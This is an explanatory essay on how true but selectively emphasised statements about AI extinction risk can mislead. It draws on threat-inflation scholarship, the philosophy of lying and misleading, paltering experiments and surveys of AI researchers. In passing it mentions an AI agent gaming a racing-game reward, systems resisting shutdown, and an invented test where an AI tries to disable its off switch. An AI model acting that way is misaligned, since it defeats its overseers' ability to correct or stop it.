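# When selective emphasis in AI risk messaging becomes exaggeration

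## What does it mean to call a warning about AI exaggerated?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than 150 million views for Coxon's post. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, called the alarm overblown. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", though he granted that some of what Coxon said was true.

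To call a warning about AI exaggerated is to say that it creates more worry than the evidence supports. Someone can therefore think AI is dangerous and still find a particular warning exaggerated, or think the danger is small and find the warning fair.

### The danger and the argument for it

AI extinction risk is the possibility that AI systems cause the death of every human being. Most surveys of AI researchers ask about a broader outcome, either human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This includes futures in which people are alive but no longer in charge, so its probability is at least as high as that of extinction alone and may be much higher.

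Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) sets out the basic argument, although it is sceptical of it. Developers first build a system with general intelligence, which matches or surpasses people across most kinds of thinking. They then set it to improve itself, and since it learns faster than they do, it soon far surpasses them and becomes what is usually called a superintelligence. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system pursues what its makers intended, which is the alignment problem. This problem has already appeared on a small scale, when an agent trained to collect points in a racing game went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Finally, nearly any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal without resources or while it is off. In the philosopher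 Nick Bostrom's example, a superintelligence with the goal of making paper clips ends up fighting humans, who want to stop it and are using things it needs. A system much cleverer than its opponents would probably win.

People dispute every one of these steps. Optimists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), point out that societies have usually fixed such problems as they emerged, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Brookings' main objection in July 2025 was that it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research. That objection now looks weaker, because Hubinger's follow-up post, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces, describes AI self-improvement as "happening faster than we thought". Still, a reader who finds each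 step possible can't tell from the steps alone whether the risk is 1, 10 or 50 percent, and most of the room for exaggeration lies in the choice of number.

### Threat inflation

Foreign policy scholars call this kind of exaggeration "threat inflation". Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an effort by elites to raise concern about a threat beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They add that many scholars, including some contributors to their volume, find the definition imperfect.

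Much of this literature is about the American debate of 2002 and 2003 over invading Iraq. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) asked why that debate went wrong. The "marketplace of ideas" is the theory that democracies weed out unfounded claims because the press, independent experts and the opposition scrutinise them. Kaufmann argued that this scrutiny failed because the administration controlled the intelligence agencies, publicising the analyses that suited it and suppressing others, and because the authority of the presidency gave it more credibility than outside critics, however good their information.

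Since a government may reasonably lean towards caution, Kaufmann needed a way to tell threat inflation from what he calls "ordinary conservatism". He gives four marks, any one of which is enough:

- claims beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a consistent run of worst-case assertions on questions that have little to do with one another;
- a double standard for evidence, easier on whatever supports the worst case;
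- circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions and his intentions from the weapons.

The run of worst-case assertions is most directly relevant to selective emphasis, which means choosing which true facts to state, repeat, put first or leave out. Each assertion may be defensible on its own. But if the questions are unrelated, an impartial analyst should find some answers worse than expected and others better, so a speaker who reports the worst answer to every question has probably been selecting. An unnamed official defended the Iraq campaign to ABC News by saying "We were not lying" and that it was "just a matter of emphasis". The case does not cleanly show that emphasis alone can inflate a threat, because Kaufmann also judged some of the administration's claims wholly baseless.

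Applying the definition to AI means asking who is speaking, how much concern results, and what a disinterested analysis would justify.

The speakers in Kaufmann's study were a president and his officials. Researchers at the leading AI companies also have inside knowledge, and Coxon said that executives and senior researchers voice fears in private that they soften for the press. But these researchers have far less control over the debate than a president does. Constantin reports that within days a top Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The definition's wording also implies a purpose, which is a problem because scholars still disagree about whether the Bush administration believed its own claims. If the subject is what an audience ends up believing, the definition doesn't need to include purpose. Threat inflation then means creating more concern about a threat than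 a disinterested analysis would justify, whether or not anyone intended to.

The definition divides concern into scope (how bad) and urgency (how soon), and critics of AI warnings don't all dispute the same one. Marcus mainly disputed the urgency. In a passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he wrote that Coxon "is exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon", but he called Coxon's perspective on the companies plausible and disconcerting. James Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from before the 2026 dispute, rejected the scope outright. He called talk of an existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and listed earlier predictions of famine and overpopulation that had failed. His list is a fair reason to be suspicious of forecasts of catastrophe in general, but it doesn't address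 any step of the argument about AI.

The remaining element is the baseline, meaning the level of concern that a disinterested analysis would justify. For Iraq, a possible baseline was an October 2002 intelligence estimate, which concluded that Hussein was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction. There is no agreed assessment of that kind for AI extinction, and setting the baseline is the hardest part of using the term. Some realist scholars, whose position Thrall and Cramer summarise, think the difficulty is general. They argue that most apparent threat inflation is disagreement about how likely or how important the worst case is, and that usually nobody can tell at the time which analyses lie outside the plausible range. This is a serious objection to calling any single estimate inflated. It has less force against accusations of a double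 standard or a circular argument, which a critic can detect without knowing how large the danger is.

The term "threat inflation" reached technology policy well before the present dispute over AI. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, applied it to alarm about online child safety, privacy and cybersecurity, where speakers had warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor". He was arguing against precautionary regulation, and he treated threat inflation as the central device of what he called technopanics, meaning intense public, political and academic reactions to a new technology. He described the rhetoric as "empirically false or at least greatly blown out of proportion". These are two different faults, because a fact-checker can expose a false claim by checking the facts, whereas a critic who says that a claim is out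 of proportion needs some view of the right proportion.

### Four things that pass for exaggeration

Four things often go under the one name, and an invented example of each may help to keep them apart.

A false statement gets the facts wrong. For example, a campaigner might tell a meeting that an AI system shut down a city's water supply last spring, when no such thing happened. By the common definition, he is lying if he knows the story is untrue and mistaken if he believes it. Either way, the audience is misinformed, and checking the record will show that the story is false.

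A warning can also be a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because it omits a fact needed to interpret it correctly. For example, a newsletter might accurately report that an AI system tried to disable its own off switch in forty test runs, but omit that the testers carried out a hundred thousand runs and that in those forty they had ordered the system to keep working at any cost. Readers would then think the behaviour was common and spontaneous, and a fact-checker who looked only at the newsletter's statement would find no error.

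A sincere estimate may prove too high. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI-caused national blackout by 2035 at 20 percent and publishes her full reasoning. Two years later, engineers show that she overlooked a set of manual controls, and she revises the figure to 2 percent. She overestimated the danger but hid nothing, so her readers could find the mistake. If 2035 had passed without a blackout, that alone would not have shown her estimate was wrong, because an event with a 20 percent chance fails to happen four times out of five.

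The remaining case is legitimate emphasis. An engineer has ten minutes before a parliamentary committee and spends eight of them on loss of control over AI. She says she thinks it is unlikely, gives the range of expert opinion, and explains that she is focusing on it because the committee could do something about it. Although she spends much less time on other subjects, the members leave with a roughly accurate idea of the risk.

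False statements, half-truths and mistaken estimates can all raise concern above the baseline, so all three can produce threat inflation in the sense above. A false statement needs a correction, a half-truth needs the missing fact, and a mistaken estimate needs a better analysis. Half-truths are hard to distinguish from legitimate emphasis because both consist of selected true statements. The difference lies in the belief the audience forms, which depends on what the audience already knows. Engineers familiar with the tests, for example, could read the newsletter's sentence about the off switch without being misled.

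### What an expert estimate is

Hubinger's 10 percent figure for extinction by AI is an expert estimate, meaning a probability based on a person's judgment rather than a measured frequency. An insurer can give a class of drivers a 5 percent chance of an accident this year by counting past accidents among many such drivers, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that the figure is Hubinger's own view and that Anthropic has not officially assigned that probability to extinction. Because he wrote "more than" 10 percent, the figure is only a lower bound.

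Some critics doubt that probabilities of AI disaster mean anything. Talking Points Memo objects that people in the AI companies assign probabilities to things they have no framework for, and that most of those who expect disaster know little about the fields it would supposedly come from. This is a strong objection to precise estimates, because there is no track record of AI extinctions against which to check whether a forecaster's 10 percent should have been 3. It is a weaker objection to using numbers at all, because without them, two people who both say that AI "might" kill everyone seem to agree, even if one thinks the chance is 10 percent and the other 0.1 percent.

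When several experts give estimates, somebody has to choose how to report them. Suppose that five experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 1, 2, 5, 12 and 80 percent. The median, the middle value once the numbers are in order, is 5 percent. The mean is their sum divided by five:

(1 + 2 + 5 + 12 + 80) / 5 = 100 / 5 = 20 percent.

The maximum is 80 percent. One article could say that the typical expert sees a 5 percent chance (the median), another that experts on average see a 20 percent chance (the mean), and a third that experts put the risk as high as 80 percent. All three would accurately report the same five answers. The mean is higher than four of the five answers because of the single answer of 80 percent. If that expert had said 10 percent instead, the mean would have dropped to 6 percent and the maximum to 12 percent, while the median would have stayed at 5 percent.

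Each of the three figures suits a different purpose. The median shows what an expert in the middle of the group thinks. Someone who considers all five experts equally likely to be right, and wants one probability to act on, has good reason to use the mean, because it accounts for the possibility that the most worried expert is right. The maximum shows how high the estimates go. Readers are misled when they mistake one figure for another, for instance by taking the maximum as what experts generally believe.

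### The question, and the matter of motive

If every statement in a warning about extinction from AI is true, but the speaker has chosen them all from one side, how does the audience come to overestimate the danger, and when does the result count as threat inflation?

Much of the September argument was about why the speaker made that choice, which is a different question. The Los Angeles Times notes that some cynics think the largest AI companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) calls the extinction story one that the industry itself has imposed. Coxon responded to such suspicions by saying that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. His answer may well settle whether he was sincere, but not whether his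 readers came away with too high an estimate of the risk, since people can inflate a threat or describe it accurately whether they are sincere or self-interested.

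## Can a speaker deceive by saying only true things?

Yes, and philosophers have an old example. Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, was fleeing his persecutors by boat. When they began to catch up, he turned round and approached them in disguise. They asked whether he had seen Athanasius. In Barber's *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (2019), he replies, "He is near; make haste and you will soon pass him." This was true, but he said it so that they would take him for a stranger and hurry on.

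In a more recent case, from January 1998, President Bill Clinton denied an affair with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, by saying that there "is" no improper relationship. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reprints the exchange that followed. The interviewer, Jim Lehrer, asked whether Clinton "had" no sexual relationship with her, and Clinton answered in the present tense: "There is not a sexual relationship—that is accurate." The relationship had ended months before. The philosopher Jennifer Saul analyses the denial in a 2012 book, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out her argument. If "is" refers only to the present, Clinton misled his audience without lying, because his statement was true but conveyed that there had never been such a relationship.

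Lying and misleading differ in other ways too. Following Saul, Viebahn (2021) notes in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction* that a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, whereas a speaker who fools nobody hasn't misled anyone. Lying also has to be intentional, but people can mislead by accident. Philosophers who compare the two usually mean deliberate attempts to mislead. The wider sense, which includes accidental misleading, matters more for a warning's effect on its audience, because a newsletter can leave thousands of readers with a false belief that nobody on its staff intended.

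### From what a speaker says to what she conveys

The standard explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. He thought that people in conversation assume the other person is cooperating, and he spelled out this assumption as a set of maxims. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), give as much information as the conversation needs and no more (quantity), stay relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). An implicature is what a listener infers by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. In one of Grice's examples, a professor writes a reference for a philosophy student and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. Readers assume that the professor would have praised the student's philosophy if he could, and conclude that the student is no good at it.

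A sentence about AI risk can work in the same way. Suppose that a survey asks 200 AI researchers for the chance of human extinction from AI. Six of them answer 50 percent, and the median answer is 5 percent. A campaigner who knows these results meets a city councillor, who asks how dangerous the experts think AI is. She replies, "Some experts put the risk at 50 percent." The councillor can then reason as follows:

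1. She is telling the truth, so there are experts who gave that figure.
2. She is answering the question, which was about experts in general. The opinions of a few unusual people would hardly answer it.
3. She is giving as much information as the question calls for. If nearly all the other experts had given much lower figures, that would be important, and she could have mentioned it in a few words.
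4. She follows the subject closely, so she would know if they had.
5. She didn't mention it, so presumably they didn't, and 50 percent is a fairly typical thing for an expert to think.

The councillor's conclusion is false, but each step towards it is reasonable and the councillor has not been careless. Webber (2015), in *Honesty Distinguishes Lying From Misleading*, a short conference paper, points out that listeners naturally make such inferences without explicitly thinking about them. He adds that a listener with no reason for suspicion should form the resulting belief, since conversation depends on people relying on one another in this way.

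However, the councillor is unlikely to think that most experts expect a 50 percent chance of extinction. By the maxim of quantity, a speaker who could truthfully say "most" would normally say it, so "some" tends to convey "not most". He is more likely to picture a sizeable minority, and to treat 50 percent as within the normal range of expert opinion. In fact, the six are 3 percent of the group, and their answer is ten times the median. If the campaigner had said "six of the 200", the councillor would not have made that inference.

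Grice also gave a test for distinguishing what a speaker implies from what she says. She can take back something she only implied without contradicting herself. The campaigner could have added "but nearly all the others put it far lower", whereas adding "but no expert puts it at 50 percent" would have contradicted what she said. Because she can take back the implication, she can also defend herself afterwards by insisting that she only said "some".

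### Where lying ends and misleading begins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The campaigner believes her statement, so by this definition she isn't lying, whatever she wants the councillor to think.

Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Saul describes a witness who fears for his life and denies in court that he saw a murder, although he knows that everyone else knows he saw it. He can't hope to deceive anybody, yet many people would call his denial a lie. Saul's definition therefore doesn't require an intention to deceive. It says that someone lies if they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they vouch for the truth of their words, provided that they aren't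 misspeaking or using metaphor, hyperbole or irony.

Whether a speaker has lied depends on what she counts as having said. Under Saul's rule, context adds to what is said only when the sentence would otherwise be neither true nor false. Barber illustrates the rule with a child who says "I've finished" in a conversation about homework. The sentence is neither true nor false until we know what he has finished, so he has said that he finished his homework, and he may have lied. Barber contrasts him with a speaker who wants people to think she grew up an orphan and says that when she was two, her parents went to the top of their high-rise and jumped. They were jumping on a trampoline and are still alive. Her sentence is true without any addition from context, so under Saul's rule she has not lied.

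By this rule the campaigner has not lied either, because her sentence can be judged true or false without adding that 50 percent is a typical view. Her phrase "the risk" leaves her more open to the charge of lying, because nobody can judge the sentence without knowing which risk she means. If the survey had asked about extinction or disempowerment, and she was speaking in a conversation about extinction, she would arguably have said something false, and she would have lied if she knew it. But Saul holds that when a sentence has several acceptable completions, the speaker lies only if she believes all of them are false, and "the risk of extinction or disempowerment" might be an acceptable completion. As the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects, "acceptable" needs more explanation.

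Viebahn thinks it is a mistake to focus on what people say, because they can lie without saying the false thing. In one of his examples, Harry wants Rosa to think that his friend John is rich, so he asks her, "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" John has no car. Harry only asks a question, but he takes the false claim for granted in asking, and Viebahn counts this as a lie. On his account, liars commit themselves to something they believe to be false, whereas people who merely mislead avoid that commitment. He tests for commitment by imagining that the listener asks, "Do you really know that?" A speaker has committed herself if she can't consistently reply that she never claimed it.

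Viebahn's main case is a doctor whose dying patient asks after her son. The doctor saw him the day before, when he was well, but knows that he has since died. If the doctor says "He's fine", she can't dismiss the question of how she knows. But if she says "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", she can reply that she claimed only that he was fine yesterday. Viebahn admits that this reply may sound pedantic, but it is consistent. The doctor would still owe an answer to a weaker challenge, such as "What makes you think that he is still fine?", because she suggested that he is.

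The campaigner is in the same position as the doctor who chose the careful words. If the councillor asks whether she knows that 50 percent is a typical view, she can say that she never claimed it, but if he asks what makes her think so, she owes him an answer and has none. If she had instead asked him, "Why has the council ignored the fact that most experts put the risk at 50 percent?", she would have committed herself to a falsehood, and Viebahn would call the question a lie. It would not be a lie under Saul's definition, because she would have presupposed the falsehood without saying it. Viebahn's verdict seems better here, since the councillor would have as much reason to complain as if she had stated the falsehood outright.

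Barber doubts that it matters much what exactly counts as lying. He proposes asking instead whether a speaker is dishonest, meaning that she expresses something she knows to be untrue. She can express it by stating it, hinting at it or even raising an eyebrow, as long as she intends the audience to recognise what she is doing. Barber compares two ways of making a neighbour falsely believe there are foxes about: remarking, "I never realised we have foxes", and scattering the neighbour's rubbish over his lawn at night. Both are deceptive, but only the remark is dishonest, because the person scattering the rubbish does not want the neighbour to recognise it as a message.

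Whether the campaigner is dishonest therefore depends on her intentions. If she means the councillor to take her as suggesting that 50 percent is a normal estimate, she is dishonest. If she merely knows that he has an odd habit of treating any expert as speaking for the whole profession, and lets him draw that conclusion, she has deceived him without dishonesty. This makes Barber's category hard to apply to published warnings, because readers have only the words to judge by. Barber has the same difficulty with *Bronston v. United States*, a 1973 perjury case about a true but misleading answer, where he can't tell from the witness's words which kind of deception it was.

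Several researchers have tested how people outside philosophy use the word "lie". Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, found that participants gave only a couple of types of false implicature strong ratings as lies. By contrast, *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* had four hundred participants read fourteen short stories in which a speaker implied something she believed to be false, and they judged ten of the fourteen to be lies. Their ratings closely followed how far they thought the speaker had committed herself. Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, in *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, found that people also count insincere questions as lies when they convey a false presupposition.

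Meibauer (2023), in *On commitment to untruthful implicatures*, reviews such findings and concludes that ordinary people do regard untruthful implicatures as lies. He is not a neutral reviewer, since he had already defended a broad definition of lying. The gap between "a couple of types" and ten stories out of fourteen may also partly reflect which examples the researchers chose. The link with commitment is more useful because it suggests that people will tend to say the campaigner lied if they hear her as vouching for 50 percent as a normal view, and to say she didn't if they hear only a report that such experts exist. A fact-checker who rates her sentence "true" and a reader who calls it a lie may therefore agree on all the facts.

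### Silence and half-truths

Suppose instead that the campaigner had said nothing about expert estimates. On the traditional definition, she could not have lied, because lying requires a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows an exception where people have agreed to treat silence as a statement. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated his silence as a "no", and he was convicted of perjury. Some writers count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying, but this makes "lying" mean the same as "intentionally deceiving" and loses a useful distinction.

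A half-truth also leaves something out, but it gives the listener a reason to believe something false. Rogers and colleagues separate the two by what the deceiver does. Someone who deceives by omission lets a mistaken belief stand, so the listener must already hold that belief or fail to ask the right question. Someone who palters, their word for actively using true statements to create a false impression, helps cause the mistaken belief. In their example, a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate tells her that more than 100 people applied and that he interviewed the ten strongest. If he had said nothing, she might have wondered how much competition she faced, but his statements lead her to believe it is strong.

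If the councillor had no idea what experts thought, the campaigner's silence would have left him with no idea, whereas her sentence gave him a particular false belief. She withheld the median of 5 percent either way, but once she had spoken, he needed it to interpret what she had told him.

The contrast is less sharp when an audience expects regular reports. A newsletter might cover every survey of AI researchers for three years and then skip the one with the lowest figures. Someone who checked each issue separately would find no half-truth, but subscribers who rely on the newsletter will assume that there was nothing to report. Like the councillor, they are reasoning from the maxim of quantity, but they apply it to the whole series.

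### Is a lie worse than a misleading truth?

The campaigner could have given the councillor the same belief with an outright lie, such as "Fifty percent is a fairly typical estimate among experts." Saul denies that there is any general moral difference between lying and misleading, though many people would think the lie worse. In Barber's reconstruction of her argument, a difference would have to come from the outcome, the motive or the method. The outcome and the motive are the same here, and she thinks the choice between a false sentence and a misleading one matters no more than an attacker's choice between a knife and a gun. In her view, someone who has decided to deceive gains nothing morally by choosing true words and should "just go ahead and lie". She makes an exception for testimony under oath. She thinks lying seems worse because we let our judgment of a person affect our judgment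 of the act. On this account, a speaker who believes that lying is worse and lies anyway reveals something bad about her character, but her act is no worse.

One defence of the intuition is Jonathan Adler's reading of Kant, described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review. On this view, a liar is fully responsible for the false belief she causes, but a listener who draws a false conclusion from a true statement shares the responsibility, because he is a rational adult who made the inference himself. The campaigner would be responsible for saying "some experts", and the councillor for inferring "typical". Saul replies with the example of two mugging victims, one who kept to safe areas and one who wandered through dangerous ones with a bulging wallet visible. The second did more to bring about the crime, but his mugger is no less guilty. The reviewer finds the analogy imperfect, because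 a mugging happens to its victim, whereas a misled listener has to form the false belief himself.

That reply is somewhat convincing when the listener jumps to a conclusion. It is much less convincing when the listener reasons as any sensible person would, as the councillor did, and even less so when someone is reading a headline and can't ask how many experts "some" refers to.

Webber defends the intuition by arguing that a speaker can lose credibility in what she implies while keeping it in what she states. If the councillor discovers how the campaigner misled him, he will stop trusting her hints, but he can still ask exactly how many experts gave that figure and trust the answer. If she had lied, he could trust neither her hints nor her answers. Because people need to rely on one another for information and lying does more damage to credibility, Webber concludes that we should treat lying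 as worse, and should prefer misleading when we have to deceive.

Clea Rees objects that this advantage exists only if the listener already suspects something and can ask about it. Webber answers that he is defending a general attitude towards lying, not comparing the consequences of particular deceptions. But her objection still largely applies to public warnings, because most readers never meet the person who wrote them.

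Rees herself argues that misleading is generally worse than lying. Listeners have to trust both what a speaker states and what she implies, and a liar exploits only the first kind of trust, while a misleader exploits both. The campaigner deceived the councillor by relying on his belief that her sentence was true and his belief that she had chosen it because it answered his question. But her sentence was true, so she used his trust in it without betraying it, and it isn't obvious that this makes the deception worse.

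Barber agrees with Saul that lying is not a special category, but he thinks she dismisses method too quickly. Getting a neighbour's bicycle by asking for it differs from stealing it, even if the motive and outcome are the same, because theft breaks a rule that ownership depends on. He argues that dishonest speech similarly abuses a practice everyone depends on, and that a speaker can do this as easily with a hint as with a lie. If the campaigner meant the councillor to take the hint, her sentence is wrong for the same reasons as the outright lie.

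### How well true statements deceive

Saul's argument assumes that a misleading truth can have the same outcome as a lie. Rogers and colleagues tested this in a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land that was worth far more to a buyer planning commercial development than to one planning housing. The researchers' trained assistants played the buyers, all of whom planned commercial development. When the students asked about the buyers' plans, some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others paltered, beginning with the true statement "We have only ever developed residential property before."

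Of the students who heard the truth, 92 percent believed that the buyer planned commercial development, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the palter (a true but misleading statement) and 3 percent of those who heard the lie. Students who heard the truth would accept an average of $53.6 million for the land, compared with $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. Neither difference between the palter and the lie was statistically significant. Each group had fewer than thirty students, so the study could easily have missed a small advantage for lying, but it clearly shows that a true statement can mislead most of the people who hear it. The students had no other source of information about the buyer's plans and no warning that he might mislead them, so the result doesn't show how well people detect selective emphasis when they expect it.

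The students then learned what the buyer had planned. On a seven-point scale, their trust in him fell by about 1.9 points if he had paltered and 2.2 if he had lied. These similar drops count somewhat against Webber's expectation that a misleader keeps more credibility than a liar. But the researchers asked only about trust in general, not whether the students would still believe a direct answer.

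Speakers distinguish between lying and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In an online experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. One group could either admit the fault or lie about it, and 55 percent lied. The other group could either admit it or palter, by saying truthfully that the car drove well and had started in freezing weather the week before, and 71 percent paltered. They did so even though paltering gave them only a 60 percent chance of a sale and a $1 bonus, compared with 80 percent for lying. In a survey of 184 executives, 52 percent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21 percent said they lied outright.

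The survey of executives calls for caution because other researchers have questioned the data in several papers by Francesca Gino, one of the study's authors. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors report who handled the data, three of the four say she helped collect the data for that survey but for none of the other studies. The fourth says he doesn't know.

People who palter also consider themselves more honest than their listeners consider them. Rogers and colleagues had 98 pairs negotiate the same kind of land deal by online chat, and told some of the buyers to palter. Those buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, while the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. In another experiment, 255 people imagined having paltered about a car's engine. They judged themselves less ethical if the buyer had asked about the engine than if they had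 volunteered the statement. By that standard, the campaigner who palters in answer to the councillor's question acts less ethically than one who prints the same sentence in a leaflet, although the leaflet may mislead far more people.

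## What happens when only the highest estimates are quoted?

The campaigner who told a city councillor that "some experts put the risk at 50 percent" was relying on six people in an imaginary survey of 200. High estimates are more common than that in real surveys of AI researchers, so a speaker who wants an alarming number can easily find one and truthfully say that plenty of experts share it.

The newest large survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the fourth round, which took place in December 2024 but wasn't published until September 2026. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

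According to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, the researchers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Respondents answered one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean of the 1,489 answers across all three versions was 18.2 percent, with 51 percent of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent giving at least 25 percent. The median for the most general version was 10 percent. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives matching figures.

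Readers learn almost nothing about a group of survey respondents from its highest estimate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that estimates in the 2023 survey ran from 0 to 100 percent. It would therefore be true to write that AI researchers put the risk "as high as 100 percent" or "as low as zero". Both claims would probably be true of any large survey on the subject, whatever most of the respondents thought.

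### Different groups, different numbers

A speaker can also get a higher estimate by choosing a more worried group. The table compares the two latest AI Impacts surveys with three other sources. The first is a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The second is a February 2026 survey of people attending a summit on existential risk, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. The third is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which covers the audience of an event at Harvard University.

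| Group | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | not given here |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | not given here |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
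| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or disempowerment | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

The median at the bottom is roughly a hundred times the one at the top. Part of the gap comes from the questions, since extinction alone is a narrower outcome, and the Harvard survey changed the wording and offered ranges as answers. But much of it must come from who was surveyed. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. The summit attendees were leaders and prominent thinkers in the movement to reduce existential risk, and people mostly join that movement because they already think the danger is serious. They may also know more about it than other researchers do. We would expect a high median among them in either case, so we can't tell from it how much is due to knowledge and how much to selection.

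A leaflet can fairly quote the summit's 25 percent as the view of AI safety leaders. But if it attributes the figure to "AI experts", readers will take it for the view of a much larger and less worried group.

Groups that look neutral can disagree widely too. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90 percent of estimates ran from less than one in a million to 37 percent, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek, the institute polled experts and forecasters again in the spring of 2026, but asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. Those answers don't belong in the table, because such a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction, and humanity could permanently lose power without one. Bloomberg wrote that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that the next best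 answer is probably not, though the odds remain worryingly high.

Selection can also make experts look calmer than they are. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". The survey, from University College London, reached over 4,000 AI researchers, and Portfolio reports that only 3 percent of them named existential risk as their main concern. But someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about something more likely or more immediate. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83 percent of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Half of these same researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment.

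Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. In it, 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Quoting only one of these results would give readers a very different idea of what the researchers believe.

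### How easy it is to find a high estimate

Suppose a journalist picks ten researchers at random from the December 2024 respondents and quotes only the most worried. Since 26 percent gave an estimate of at least 25 percent, each person she calls has a 74 percent chance of having given a lower one. The chance that all ten gave lower ones is

0.74^10 ≈ 0.05,

so the chance of finding at least one person at 25 percent or more is

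1 − 0.74^10 ≈ 0.95.

She will therefore almost always be able to quote someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent or more, even though the median respondent said 10 percent. On average, she would find 2.6 such people in every ten.

She can get a more dramatic figure by calling more researchers. Kauk reports that the middle 90 percent of the 2023 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so roughly one researcher in twenty gave 70 percent or more. The table shows how her chances of reaching at least one of them grow with the number of calls, assuming each call is an independent draw.

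| Researchers called | Chance of at least one estimate of 25% or more | Chance of at least one estimate of 70% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 5% |
| 5 | 78% | 23% |
| 10 | 95% | 40% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 64% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 92% |

The researchers' opinions are the same in every row of the table. A reader who sees "researcher warns of 70 percent risk" can't tell whether the reporter called one person or fifty, and the quotation is much weaker evidence about researchers in general if she called fifty. A reporter could also quote only the lowest estimate. About 49 percent of the December 2024 respondents gave less than 10 percent, so ten random calls would almost certainly reach someone who thinks the danger is small.

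Journalists and campaigners don't call people at random, so high estimates are even easier for them to find. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the news site Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a list of worried insiders and critics that it billed as nine experts who warn that AI could kill everyone very soon. The list is a fair report of who was speaking out, but it can't show how common their view is. At the December 2024 rates, a journalist would need only about 35 random calls to find nine researchers who gave at least 25 percent.

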